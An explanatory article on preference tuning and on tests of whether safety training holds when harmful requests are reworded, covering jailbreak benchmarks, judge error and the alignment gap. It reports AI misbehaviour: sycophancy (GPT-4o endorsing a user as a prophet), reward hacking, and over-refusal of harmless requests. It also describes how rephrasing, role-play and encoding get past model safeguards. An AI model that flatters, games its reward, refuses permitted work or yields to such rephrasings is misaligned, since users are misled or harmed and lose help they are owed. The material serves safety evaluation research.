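# How preference-tuned language models behave when prompts are reworded

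## Preference tuning, the alignment gap and reworded prompts

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers use it late in building a chat assistant, and they rely on it to make the assistant try to help, make fewer things up and decline harmful requests. The judgments cover a limited set of prompts, each phrased in one way. When users ask for the same things in other words, the answers sometimes change.

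### From text prediction to preference tuning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. The resulting base model continues a prompt rather than answering it. For example, given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may add more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

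In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trainers pair prompts with good answers, and the model learns to respond by imitating those answers token by token. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 such prompts for the SFT stage of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Some prompts came from OpenAI's customers and others from the contractors who also wrote the answers. With SFT, the model sees only one answer to each prompt, so it gets no signal about which of two passable answers is better or which kinds of answer to avoid.

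Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that signal. Labellers rank several answers to the same prompt, and trainers use the rankings to fit a reward model, a second network that scores any answer with a single number. The language model writes answers to another set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning step. Labellers preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

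*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, DPO, that trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, while a built-in constraint keeps the model close to its starting point. DPO still has a reward, implicit in how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, so the question of whether the reward is right can be asked of DPO as well as RLHF.

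Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces human judgments about harm with a model's judgments. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. In the first phase, a model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, then trains on the revisions, which is a form of SFT. In the second phase, which is preference tuning, a model picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and its choices train a reward model for reinforcement learning. The method still uses human labels for helpfulness.

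Current assistants go through more stages than these. The 2026 recipes in Lambert's survey include long runs of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the merging of several specialist models into one. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes preference tuning, in which the judge is a learned model, from the newer reinforcement learning, in which the judge is a program, such as a unit test.

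### The proxy reward, the true utility and the gap

A learned judge can be wrong. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, gives the error a notation. The proxy reward, r, is the score that training optimizes, learned from limited feedback. The true utility, U, is how good an answer really is by the intended standard. The alignment gap is the average difference between them over prompts and answers:

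Δ = E[r − U]

Suppose someone asks an assistant to convert an oven temperature of 350 °F to Celsius. The assistant thanks them for the question and explains the formula correctly, but gives 197 °C instead of 177 °C. A reward model that has learned to reward courtesy and clear layout scores the answer r = 0.9. A careful checker gives some credit for the formula and none for the number, so U = 0.3, and the reward model overrates the answer by 0.6. When another person asks the same question, the assistant replies only "177 °C", which scores r = 0.6 and U = 0.9, so the reward model underrates this answer by 0.3. The average gap Δ over the two answers is only 0.15 because the two errors partly cancel.

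This kind of overrating is well documented. Before Constitutional AI, Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and Bai and colleagues say this is why their earlier assistant often refused controversial questions. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that, in a case Lambert recounts, it endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Lambert attributes this to preference data, which can give too much weight to sounding supportive. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked the open model OLMo-3-7B through its training stages and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. Readers can make the same error as reward models. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language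 Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that a polished and confident style can lead people to trust answers whose reasoning has failed.

Δ is hard to measure because nobody observes U directly. Researchers estimate it with expert review, independent tests or a stronger model acting as judge, all of which can also err. Calculating Δ also requires the proxy and U to share a common scale. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that the gap changes whenever the proxy's units or zero point change, and that reporting the gap does not replace reporting the two averages separately.

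Preference data do not provide such a scale. A comparison records which of two answers was preferred, but not by how much. As *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues, a reward model can therefore rank answers correctly even if its scores are far from the true ones in size. Reworded prompts make this worse. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to r any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model under that reward. Two wordings of one request are two prompts, so a reward model could score every answer 0.2 higher under the second wording than under the first and still fit the comparisons equally well. Δ would then differ by 0.2 between the wordings even if the answers were the same. A comparison of gaps across wordings is therefore only as reliable as the calibration of r across prompts.

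### Why a change of wording is a distribution shift

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives later. A prompt is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training prompts. This is most obvious when the subject is new, such as a medical question put to a model trained only on law, but a prompt on a familiar subject can also be out-of-distribution because of its wording. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, so two sentences that a reader understands as the same request are different inputs, and the model must have learned that they call for the same answer.

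Any set of training prompts samples both what people ask for and how they phrase it. Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's web interface, and they were mostly in English. A request phrased the way those customers wrote resembles the training prompts, but the same request in legal language or in the clipped style of a search query may not.

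During RLHF, the language model's answers move away from those on which the reward model learned. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well but fail the real aim, as a distribution shift of this kind. To limit it, trainers penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. They compute this penalty on the training prompts, so it does not directly limit how the model responds to wordings that were not among them.

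Models can still answer well when the wording is unfamiliar. InstructGPT often handled questions about code and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Lambert recounts a contrasting experiment by Chu and colleagues on models that follow directions through city streets. Training used absolute directions (north, east) and the test used relative ones (left, right). SFT lowered accuracy per step on the test from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it from 80.8% to 91.8%. These figures do not carry over to chat assistants, because the test changed the labels for actions rather than the wording of a request, and the reinforcement learning did not use human preferences. But they show that a skill can depend heavily on the surface form of its training examples, and that the training method can determine whether it does. For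 preference tuning itself, Gaikwad reports a wider gap on rephrased prompts under every method tested, including DPO and Constitutional AI.

### Paraphrase and adversarial rephrasing

A paraphrase is a rewording that keeps the prompt's meaning and wasn't chosen for its effect on the model. An adversarial rephrasing is a rewording that a tester selected, or found by trial and error, to make the model fail. Here is one harmless request in four wordings.

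| Wording | How the tester came by it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt? | It resembles the training prompts | Original |
| What is the best way to remove red wine from cotton? | The tester wrote it to mean the same and kept it whatever the answer | Paraphrase |
| spilled red wine on my cotton shirt, how do i get it out | The tester wrote it to mean the same and kept it whatever the answer | Paraphrase |
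| A cotton shirt has a red wine stain. Please advise on its removal. | The tester tried twenty wordings and kept this one because the advice that came back was wrong | Adversarial rephrasing |

The last sentence counts as adversarial only because of how the tester selected it. If the tester had written it once and kept it regardless of the result, it would be a paraphrase. This selection has a large effect on the measured failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 5% of wordings and, for simplicity, that each wording fails independently. A tester who tries one paraphrase per request will measure a failure rate of 5%. A tester who tries twenty, and counts the request as failed if any of them fails, will measure 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The lower figure is relevant to ordinary users who happen to phrase things differently, and the higher one to someone willing to keep trying.

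Published tests cover both kinds of rewording, and some mix them. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, uses language models to write two paraphrases of each prompt that keep the underlying preference but vary syntax and word choice. Gaikwad's out-of-distribution prompts include both paraphrases and adversarial rephrasings, so an average over them is hard to assign to either group of users.

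### Unsafe answers and the alignment gap

Most experiments on rewording measure the unsafe-answer rate rather than Δ. This rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives an answer that a judge scores as harmful. The score is a judgment about U and does not use the proxy reward, which is usually unavailable because a finished assistant returns only text to the tester.

A rise in unsafe answers lowers average U, but the effect on Δ also depends on r. For example, an assistant might average r = 0.8 and U = 0.7 on familiar wordings, a gap of 0.1. On reworded prompts, harmful answers might become more common and lower U to 0.5. If r stays at 0.8, the gap triples to 0.3. If r drops to 0.6, the gap stays at 0.1 even though the assistant now does more harm. If r drops to 0.4, the gap turns negative.

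These outcomes point to different faults. If r stays high, the reward model is scoring harmful answers as though they were good, and more training against it would not help. If r falls along with U, the reward model is scoring harmful answers correctly, but the language model has not carried its trained behaviour over to the new wording. A wider range of training prompts might be enough to fix that. The unsafe-answer rate looks the same in both cases, so a rise in it is evidence that Δ has grown, and fairly good evidence if there is reason to think r held steady, but it is not a measurement of Δ.

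The unsafe-answer rate also covers only part of U. An assistant that refuses to discuss the wine stain because of unusual phrasing has given a worse answer, but this over-refusal (refusing a harmless request) doesn't change the rate. The gap can also widen while U stays the same. Wahi reports a production system in which a prompt change raised an automated judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change.

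## How a rephrasing test is built and scored

A rephrasing test checks whether a model treats different wordings of the same request alike. The tester chooses prompts, rewords them, checks that the meaning hasn't changed, and collects the model's answers. A judge scores the answers, and the tester compares the scores for each prompt with those for its rewordings. The tester also puts harmless requests through the same steps, to catch a model that avoids unsafe answers by refusing too much. An error at any step can look like a change in the model's behaviour, and the hardest error to rule out is a rewording that changed what the prompt meant.

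### Choosing the prompts

Testers usually want prompts that the model refuses in their plain form, because rewording can change little if the model already answers unsafely. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, kept only requests that the model under test had refused. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, used a looser filter. They ran a public set of about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely. In each category of harm, they took the 75 prompts that the most models had answered safely, and two reviewers picked 24 of these, favouring short and direct ones.

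Keeping only the prompts that a model first answered safely distorts the baseline. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to any harmful prompt 5% of the time, whatever the wording. A tester runs 100 harmful prompts once and drops the five or so that got unsafe answers. The unsafe-answer rate for the remaining prompts is zero, but only because of the selection. If the tester ran them again unchanged, about 5% of the answers would be unsafe. A tester who reworded them first would wrongly attribute that rise to the rewording. Rerunning the original prompts unchanged and using the new answers as the baseline avoids this error.

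Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, controlled for variation between runs. They put 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to GPT-4o 100 times each, and 3 of the requests drew at least one unsafe answer. When they instead tried about 1,000 paraphrases of each request, 67 of the 100 requests did. The paraphrases gave each request about ten times as many tries, but that alone could be expected to raise the 3 to 30 at most, so variation between runs doesn't explain the result.

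Public prompts can also skew the results, because a model may have trained on them. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o and other newer models had trained on the JailbreakBench requests, since these models refused the originals so consistently. If so, the test compares prompts the model has trained on with prompts it hasn't. This fairly tests how far training carries over to new wordings, but it may exaggerate the effect of rewording a request that the model has never seen in any form. Maple and colleagues also used public prompts, and plan to move to a set that MLCommons, the industry consortium behind their benchmark, keeps private.

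### Checking that the meaning is the same

A language model can write hundreds of rewordings in minutes, but deciding whether they all ask for the same thing takes judgment. Rewording can remove the harmful part of a request, in which case a helpful answer is not a failure. It can also add details that change what the model is being asked to do.

One automatic check uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. Addepalli and colleagues define the distance between an original x and a rewording x′ as

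d(x, x′) = 1 − cos(Enc(x), Enc(x′))

where Enc is the embedding model, and they treat a rewording as close if d is below a chosen limit. This measures shared content better than it measures shared meaning. "Which stain removers are safe for cotton?" and "Which stain removers are not safe for cotton?" have almost all their words in common and would probably land close together, but the right answer to one is the wrong answer to the other.

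A stricter check compares the content piece by piece. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of over-refusal, used rewritings at three distances from the original. The closest keep every entity, event and action and change only the words. The next may drop one of these, and the furthest may drop any number. For the request about red wine on a cotton shirt, the three might be "spilled red wine on my cotton shirt, how do i get it out", "How do I get a stain out of a cotton shirt?" and "How should I wash a shirt?" Only the first is a paraphrase. A tester who runs all three can see whether new wording alone changes the model's behaviour or whether the content has to change too.

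A rewriting model may change a prompt's meaning even when instructed to preserve it, so people still need to check the pairs before they see any answers. If a tester sees the answers first and then discards the rewordings that produced inconvenient results, the remaining ones no longer count as paraphrases.

Heverin's study shows how easily a rewording becomes a different request. It used five kinds of change, all intended to preserve the meaning: giving the model a role, altering the amount of detail, adding limits, making the request hypothetical, and making it more abstract. But changes to detail, limits and abstraction can change what the person is asking for. For example, a request for an overview of French cooking asks for something different from a request for a soufflé recipe. A model may therefore be right both to refuse detailed instructions for something dangerous and to give a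 general description of it.

The same doubt applies to a widely quoted result. In the talk *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli (2025) reported that GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers to the original requests but had an attack success rate above 90% on naturally worded related ones. The summary on the talk's web page presents this rate as the share of reworded requests that GPT-4o answered. The earlier paper instead counts the original requests for which at least one of about 1,000 related questions drew an unsafe answer, which was 89 out of 100. On average, about 36 of the 1,000 related questions (3.6%) drew one.

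The related questions covered the subject around each original and could contain details that the original lacked. Plain paraphrases succeeded at least once for 67 originals, compared with 89 for the related questions, and averaged about 22 successes per 1,000. In a separate analysis of GPT-3.5, the success rate fell as Addepalli and colleagues required greater similarity to the original. Some of the headline effect therefore probably comes from changes in content. The paraphrase result is better evidence about wording, and if the paraphrases kept the meaning, it still shows that some refusals did not carry over to reworded prompts.

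### Collecting and judging the answers

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which makes a test easier to repeat but shows only one of the answers users might get. Addepalli and colleagues tested at both zero and higher settings. In one experiment at temperature 1, they sent each question four times and counted it as a success only if at least three answers were unsafe. Even by that rule, on GPT-4, at least one paraphrase succeeded for 41% of the original questions, and at least one related question succeeded for 82%.

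The judge then needs a definition of "unsafe". Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because researchers define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others require one that serves the harmful purpose. The MLCommons benchmark scores each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on whether it gives practical help. In nine of the eleven categories of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. An answer that condemns the act and then gives usable instructions is therefore unsafe, while a neutral answer containing only common knowledge is safe.

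Which prompt the judge reads alongside the answer also matters. Addepalli's judge read the reworded prompt, whereas the MLCommons judge uses the original as context. If a rewording has drifted into a harmless question and the model answers it harmlessly, both judges should call the answer safe, and the test then counts the model as having resisted a harmful request it never received. Whichever prompt the judge reads, the test also needs to check that the rewording kept the original meaning.

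Automatic judges make many errors. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) tested five candidate judges on answers with known labels. One missed 84.8% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the safe ones, while another missed 11.4% and wrongly flagged 75.9%. Using one instead of the other would give a very different unsafe-answer rate for the same answers.

A little algebra shows what such errors do to a comparison. Let p be the true unsafe-answer rate, s the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

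m = s·p + f·(1 − p)

If the judge catches the same share of unsafe answers (s) and wrongly flags the same share of safe ones (f) for originals and rewordings, the measured rise in unsafe answers is the true rise multiplied by (s − f). The judge in the 2026 MLCommons benchmark caught 83.6% of unsafe answers in a hand-labelled sample and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, a true rise of 10 points would be measured as 4.6. But if rewording makes the judge flag more safe answers, the measured rate can rise even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. MLCommons (2026) recommends checking a judge separately on each family of rewritten prompts, because an overall error rate can hide poor performance on one family.

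### Comparing each prompt with its own rewordings

A hypothetical test uses 200 harmful prompts, each with one paraphrase that has passed the meaning check. The model gives unsafe answers to 4 of the originals and 24 of the paraphrases.

| | Safe answer to paraphrase | Unsafe answer to paraphrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer to original | 174 | 22 | 196 |
| Unsafe answer to original | 2 | 2 | 4 |
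| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The unsafe-answer rate rises from 2% to 12%, or by 10 points. All of this comes from the 24 prompts whose result changed: 22 became unsafe and 2 became safe, a net change of 20 in 200. With b changes to unsafe and c changes to safe among n prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

which here is 1.96 × √22 ÷ 200, or about 4.6 points. The rise is therefore likely to lie between about 5 and 15 points. If wording made no difference, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 22 to 2 would occur about once in 28,000 tests.

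With two separate sets of 200 prompts, one plain and one paraphrased, the margin would be about 4.9 points, so pairing adds little precision in this example. It helps more when the original prompts often get unsafe answers. If 60 originals and 80 paraphrases had received unsafe answers, again with 22 answers becoming unsafe and 2 becoming safe, the paired margin would still be 4.6 points, but the unpaired margin would be 9.3. Pairing also ensures that both sets cover the same requests. The margin accounts only for chance, so misjudged answers or paraphrases that change a request's meaning could shift the 10-point difference without widening the margin.

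A rephrasing test also needs to count answers that change from unsafe to safe. If 12 answers became unsafe and 12 became safe, the total number of unsafe answers would stay the same even though 24 answers had changed. Goel and colleagues count changes in both directions, and they interpret frequent changes both ways as a sign that a model's safety on plain prompts is largely separate from its resistance to rewritten ones.

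Many tests use several rewordings of each prompt. A prompt that fails in one wording is more likely to fail in another, so the results are not independent. Treating 25 rewordings each of 200 prompts as 5,000 independent trials usually makes the margin of error much too small. A simple solution is to average the results for each prompt, then calculate the margin of error from the 200 averages.

### Average and worst-of-k scores

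An average score counts every rewording separately, while a worst-of-k score counts a prompt as failed if any of its k rewordings gets an unsafe answer. The earlier calculation, in which 5% rose to 64% over 20 tries, assumed the same risk on every prompt. But a model could also average 5% by giving unsafe answers to half the wordings of one prompt in ten and none of the wordings of the rest. After 20 tries, it would then fail on 0.1 × (1 − 0.5²⁰), or about 10%, of prompts.

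| Rewordings tried per prompt | 5% risk on every prompt | 50% risk on a tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

The two models would need different repairs. With the first, someone can eventually get an unsafe answer to almost any request by rewording it enough times. With the second, the developer can look for what the failing tenth have in common.

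The data for this comparison come from Heverin's January 2026 study of refusal stability, which tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 with 66 refused requests and GPT-4o with 65. These included requests for malicious software and ransom notes. Each request had 25 rewordings, written without reference to the models' answers. Heverin coded 3,274 answers by hand as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The last row below shows how many requests would have failed at least once if every rewording had the same independent risk of failure.

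| Result | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings with full compliance | 3.58% | 3.38% |
| Rewordings with partial compliance | 1.70% | 0.98% |
| Rewordings with any compliance | 5.28% | 4.37% |
| Requests with at least one such rewording | 31.8% | 27.7% |
| The same, if risk were uniform | 74% | 67% |

All 87 of GPT-4.1's failures came from 21 of its 66 requests. The thing requested mattered more than the family of rewording. Requests for the text of ransom notes succeeded in 24.0% of rewordings on GPT-4.1 and 16.0% on GPT-4o, while requests for malware code never succeeded on either. Differences between the five families were small, with Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) below 0.09 for both models.

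Heverin concludes that tests with a single wording overestimate safety. The uneven spread of failures is a good reason to try several wordings, but the study can't show how large the overestimate is. The original prompts had a perfect refusal rate because only refused prompts were included, and Heverin reports no matching reruns of them. The average of about 5% could therefore include ordinary variation between runs, as well as the effects of rewordings that changed the request.

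The choice of score can reverse a result. Addepalli and colleagues give several thresholds for the same questions, about 1,000 per original.

| Model and type of question | Originals with at least 1 unsafe answer | At least 10 | At least 100 | Average unsafe answers per original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, related questions | 89% | 68% | 8% | 36 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrases | 67% | 38% | 6% | 22 |
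| Mistral 7B, related questions | 97% | 79% | 40% | 95 |
| Mistral 7B, paraphrases | 91% | 90% | 75% | 357 |

On Mistral 7B, an older open model, the related questions score higher than the paraphrases if one unsafe answer is enough to count as a success, but the paraphrases produced almost four times as many unsafe answers. Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 35 of the 100 original requests, and close paraphrases of those 35 often drew unsafe answers too. A worst-of-k score is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports k and the average.

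### The MLCommons Resilience Gap

MLCommons uses paired comparison in its jailbreak benchmark, part of the AILuminate series of safety tests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, and rewording is only one way of making one. The benchmark's main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the share of safe answers to the original prompts minus the share after those prompts are rewritten as jailbreaks.

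Goel and colleagues introduced the measure in October 2025 with a draft version of the benchmark. Across 39 text models and 1,200 prompts, the share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a gap of 19.8 points. The rewritten prompts put the request inside a ready-made frame, such as a fictional scene, or disguised its text with a code or another language, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of paraphrase. It also depends heavily on which techniques the testers included, because some had large effects and one had almost none.

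In the October 2026 version, Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 264 prompts and eleven techniques. The unsafe-answer rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The models, prompts, techniques and judge all changed between versions, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that models have become safer.

Role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and structured wrappers around the request did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for the two "perturbation" categories, the closest to rewording, were between 12.0% and 14.9%, one to four points above the overall baseline. Maple and colleagues suggest that supplying a justification or a format for the answer is more effective at drawing out unsafe answers than changing the request's surface form.

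That is the best evidence in the benchmark on rewording by itself, and it suggests a small average effect. But it measures adversarial rephrasing rather than paraphrase, because for each technique the testers chose the settings that had succeeded most often in trials. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the changes reworded sentences, because MLCommons keeps the techniques secret so that developers can't train against them.

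The results by category of harm are harder to interpret. Unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about indiscriminate weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%. For sexual content, the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Each baseline is based on only 192 answers, from 24 prompts given to eight models, so 1.56% is just three answers. After the rewriting, the rates for all eleven categories were between 14.78% and 22.66%. Maple and colleagues reason that the categories with the most refusals at the start had the most room for unsafe answers to increase.

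The judge's errors could also produce this convergence. If it wrongly flagged a similar share of safe answers in every category after the rewriting, the rates would move closer together regardless of how the models behaved. Its error rates on the benchmark's own answers are unknown, but they must differ from those in the hand-labelled sample. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and caught 83.6% of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of all answers, and the benchmark's rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The sample's error rates therefore can't be used to correct the published gap.

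The results also differed sharply between models. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the five larger ones, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B, gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten prompts than to the originals. They may be robust, they may have failed to understand some prompts, or the judge may have failed to decode some answers. They may also refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless. The benchmark rewrites only harmful requests, so its results can't distinguish this from robustness.

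### Harmless controls and system cards

To tell whether a model is responding to the harm in a request or to its style, a tester can apply the same rewritings to harmless requests. Suppose a model's unsafe-answer rate falls from 10% to 4% when harmful requests are written in a certain style, and its refusals of harmless requests in that style rise from 1% to 15%. The rise in refusals indicates that the model is responding at least partly to the style, even though the drop in unsafe answers looks like better safety on its own. Users who happen to write that way will have more of their harmless requests refused.

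System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain some evidence of this. In February 2026, Anthropic tested Claude models on harmless requests designed to be harder to recognise as harmless. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of them, Opus 4.5 refused 0.83%, and the new Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%. Anthropic traced the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to requests with long justifications. In one example, a medical student describes a hospital placement at length and then asks for common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 refused and cited the detailed set-up among its reasons, while Opus 4.6 answered.

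This shows that context around a harmless question can trigger a refusal, but the figures don't isolate the effect of wording. Opus 4.6 did better on the harder requests than on the standard ones. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the harder test was only in English and left out a category about high-yield explosives, where the model was more cautious. A paired test would have asked the model each question with and without its justification.

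Later cards continue to report both kinds of error. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 maintained high rates of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests, and that its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model. The low over-refusal rate shows that the model did not achieve its high harmless rates by refusing everything, but neither measure tests how its answers change when someone rewords a request.

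To test Claude Sonnet 5.5 for political bias, Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair ask for the same thing from opposite political perspectives. They are not paraphrases, since the perspective changes on purpose. Good answers to the two requests will differ in content, so the judge has to compare how well the model helped each side.

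## The 2025 experiment that measured the gap on rephrased prompts

Heverin and MLCommons counted unsafe answers, whereas Gaikwad tried to estimate the alignment gap, Δ, itself. The first version of *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, posted on 4 September 2025, included a small experiment that estimated Δ for five training methods on both familiar and reworded prompts. The claim that DPO and Constitutional AI narrow the gap but do not close it comes from this experiment, which Gaikwad had removed from the paper by mid-September.

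### Five methods on a budget of $250

Gaikwad used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and one listed as GPT-4-mini, through an API (a connection that lets outside programs use a company's models for a fee). The five methods were SFT, RLHF, DPO, Constitutional AI and ReST, or reinforced self-training. In ReST, a model writes many answers, a reward model scores them, and the first model is trained to imitate the high-scoring ones.

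Gaikwad tested each method at five levels of optimization pressure, λ, which is how strongly training pushes the model towards a high proxy reward. The experiment used three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so repeating a run with different seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. Gaikwad used a stronger judge's score in place of the true utility, U.

The experiment cost less than $250. If Gaikwad ran every combination of model, method, level and seed, that makes 150 runs at an average of no more than $1.67 each, including the answers, the judging and any training. A run at that price must have either used a training set far smaller than InstructGPT's or steered the model without training it.

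Some of the labels for models and procedures are also unclear. "GPT-4-mini" is probably an error for GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1-mini. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, lists both among the models customers can fine-tune, but lists no GPT-4-mini.

The RLHF runs are harder to explain. OpenAI's June 2025 guide, *Fine-Tuning Techniques*, covers SFT, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a grader that the customer programs scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is the closest of the three to RLHF, but GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the method works on the company's reasoning models. The Decoder reported its release for one of these, o4-mini.

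DPO on GPT-4.1 was possible by then, since Microsoft had announced it at the start of the summer. A customer could also have implemented ReST and the first phase of Constitutional AI with ordinary SFT. But RLHF on GPT-4.1 with a learned reward model wasn't available, and Gaikwad doesn't explain how the RLHF runs worked.

One possible stand-in for RLHF training is to sample several answers from the unchanged model and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This raises r, and sampling more answers increases the optimization pressure. But the results might not carry over to RLHF, which changes the model itself.

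### The fitted lines

Gaikwad summarised each method with a straight line, Δ = intercept + slope × λ. The intercept is the line's gap at zero pressure, and the slope is how much the gap grows with each unit of pressure. The last two columns below are calculated from the fitted lines at low and high pressure rather than measured.

| Method | Intercept | Slope | Implied Δ at λ = 1 | Implied Δ at λ = 5 |
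|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RLHF | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Constitutional AI | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| ReST | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

Every slope was positive, so the proxy's overestimate of the model grew with pressure under all five methods. RLHF had the steepest slope. DPO's was a little over half of that, and Constitutional AI's was also lower, with the lowest intercept of the five. These differences are the basis for saying that DPO and Constitutional AI narrow the gap, but neither method closes it, because neither line is flat or starts at zero.

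DPO narrows the gap relative to RLHF, but whether its gap is smaller than SFT's depends on the level of pressure. SFT had the lowest slope, and on the fitted lines it has the widest gap of the five at zero pressure and the narrowest at λ = 5. Its gap becomes smaller than DPO's at λ = 2.5 and smaller than Constitutional AI's at λ = 3.

### The result on reworded prompts

The fitted lines don't separate familiar prompts from reworded ones. Gaikwad's main figure for rewording is a Δ that was 0.18 higher on paraphrased prompts. Gaikwad calls this an "alignment mirage", meaning that a model seems well aligned on familiar prompts but much less so when the wording changes.

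A rise of 0.18 is larger than the intercept of any method. On the fitted lines, it equals the effect of two extra units of pressure under RLHF, or three under Constitutional AI. If the rise holds, a developer who measured the gap only on familiar wordings would have missed more than half of it in many of these runs.

Gaikwad says that the gap widened under every method but gives no separate figures for each. If 0.18 is the average increase over the five methods, the gap might have grown by 0.05 each for DPO and Constitutional AI and by about 0.27 for each of the other three, which would mean the two methods cope much better with new wordings. The average would be the same if the gap had grown by 0.36 for each of the two and by 0.06 for each of the others, which would mean they cope much worse. People cite the experiment for how well DPO or Constitutional AI holds up under rewording, but it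 provides no figure for either method.

A wider Δ also doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, since the proxy may have scored the new wordings more generously or the judge more harshly. Gaikwad gives few details about the judge, how the prompts were reworded, or whether anyone checked that the rewordings kept the meaning. The out-of-distribution set also includes adversarial rephrasings, which would widen the gap by selection alone.

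Gaikwad also tried to reduce the out-of-distribution gap by adding sets of difficult prompts, called adversarial slices, to the training data. This cut it by 20%. For example, if the gap was 0.16 on familiar prompts and 0.34 on reworded ones, a 20% cut would lower the second figure to about 0.27, still 0.11 above the first. The result is less encouraging if the test prompts resembled the added ones, because the model may then have learned only those kinds of wording.

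### What the slopes can and cannot show

The biggest weakness in the comparison between methods is that Gaikwad varied pressure with a separate control for each method, so it meant something different in each. In DPO, pressure rises as a setting called β falls. RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting point is on a different scale. SFT has no reward to push towards, so "pressure" there has to mean something like more passes over the example answers.

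A slope is the change in Δ per unit of λ, so it depends on the size of that unit. If one step of DPO's control moved the model only half as far as one step of RLHF's, DPO's slope for the same amount of movement would be 0.10, slightly above RLHF's 0.09, and the main result would reverse. Nothing in the table rules this out. A fairer comparison would plot Δ against the distance between the trained model's probabilities and the starting model's, usually measured as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

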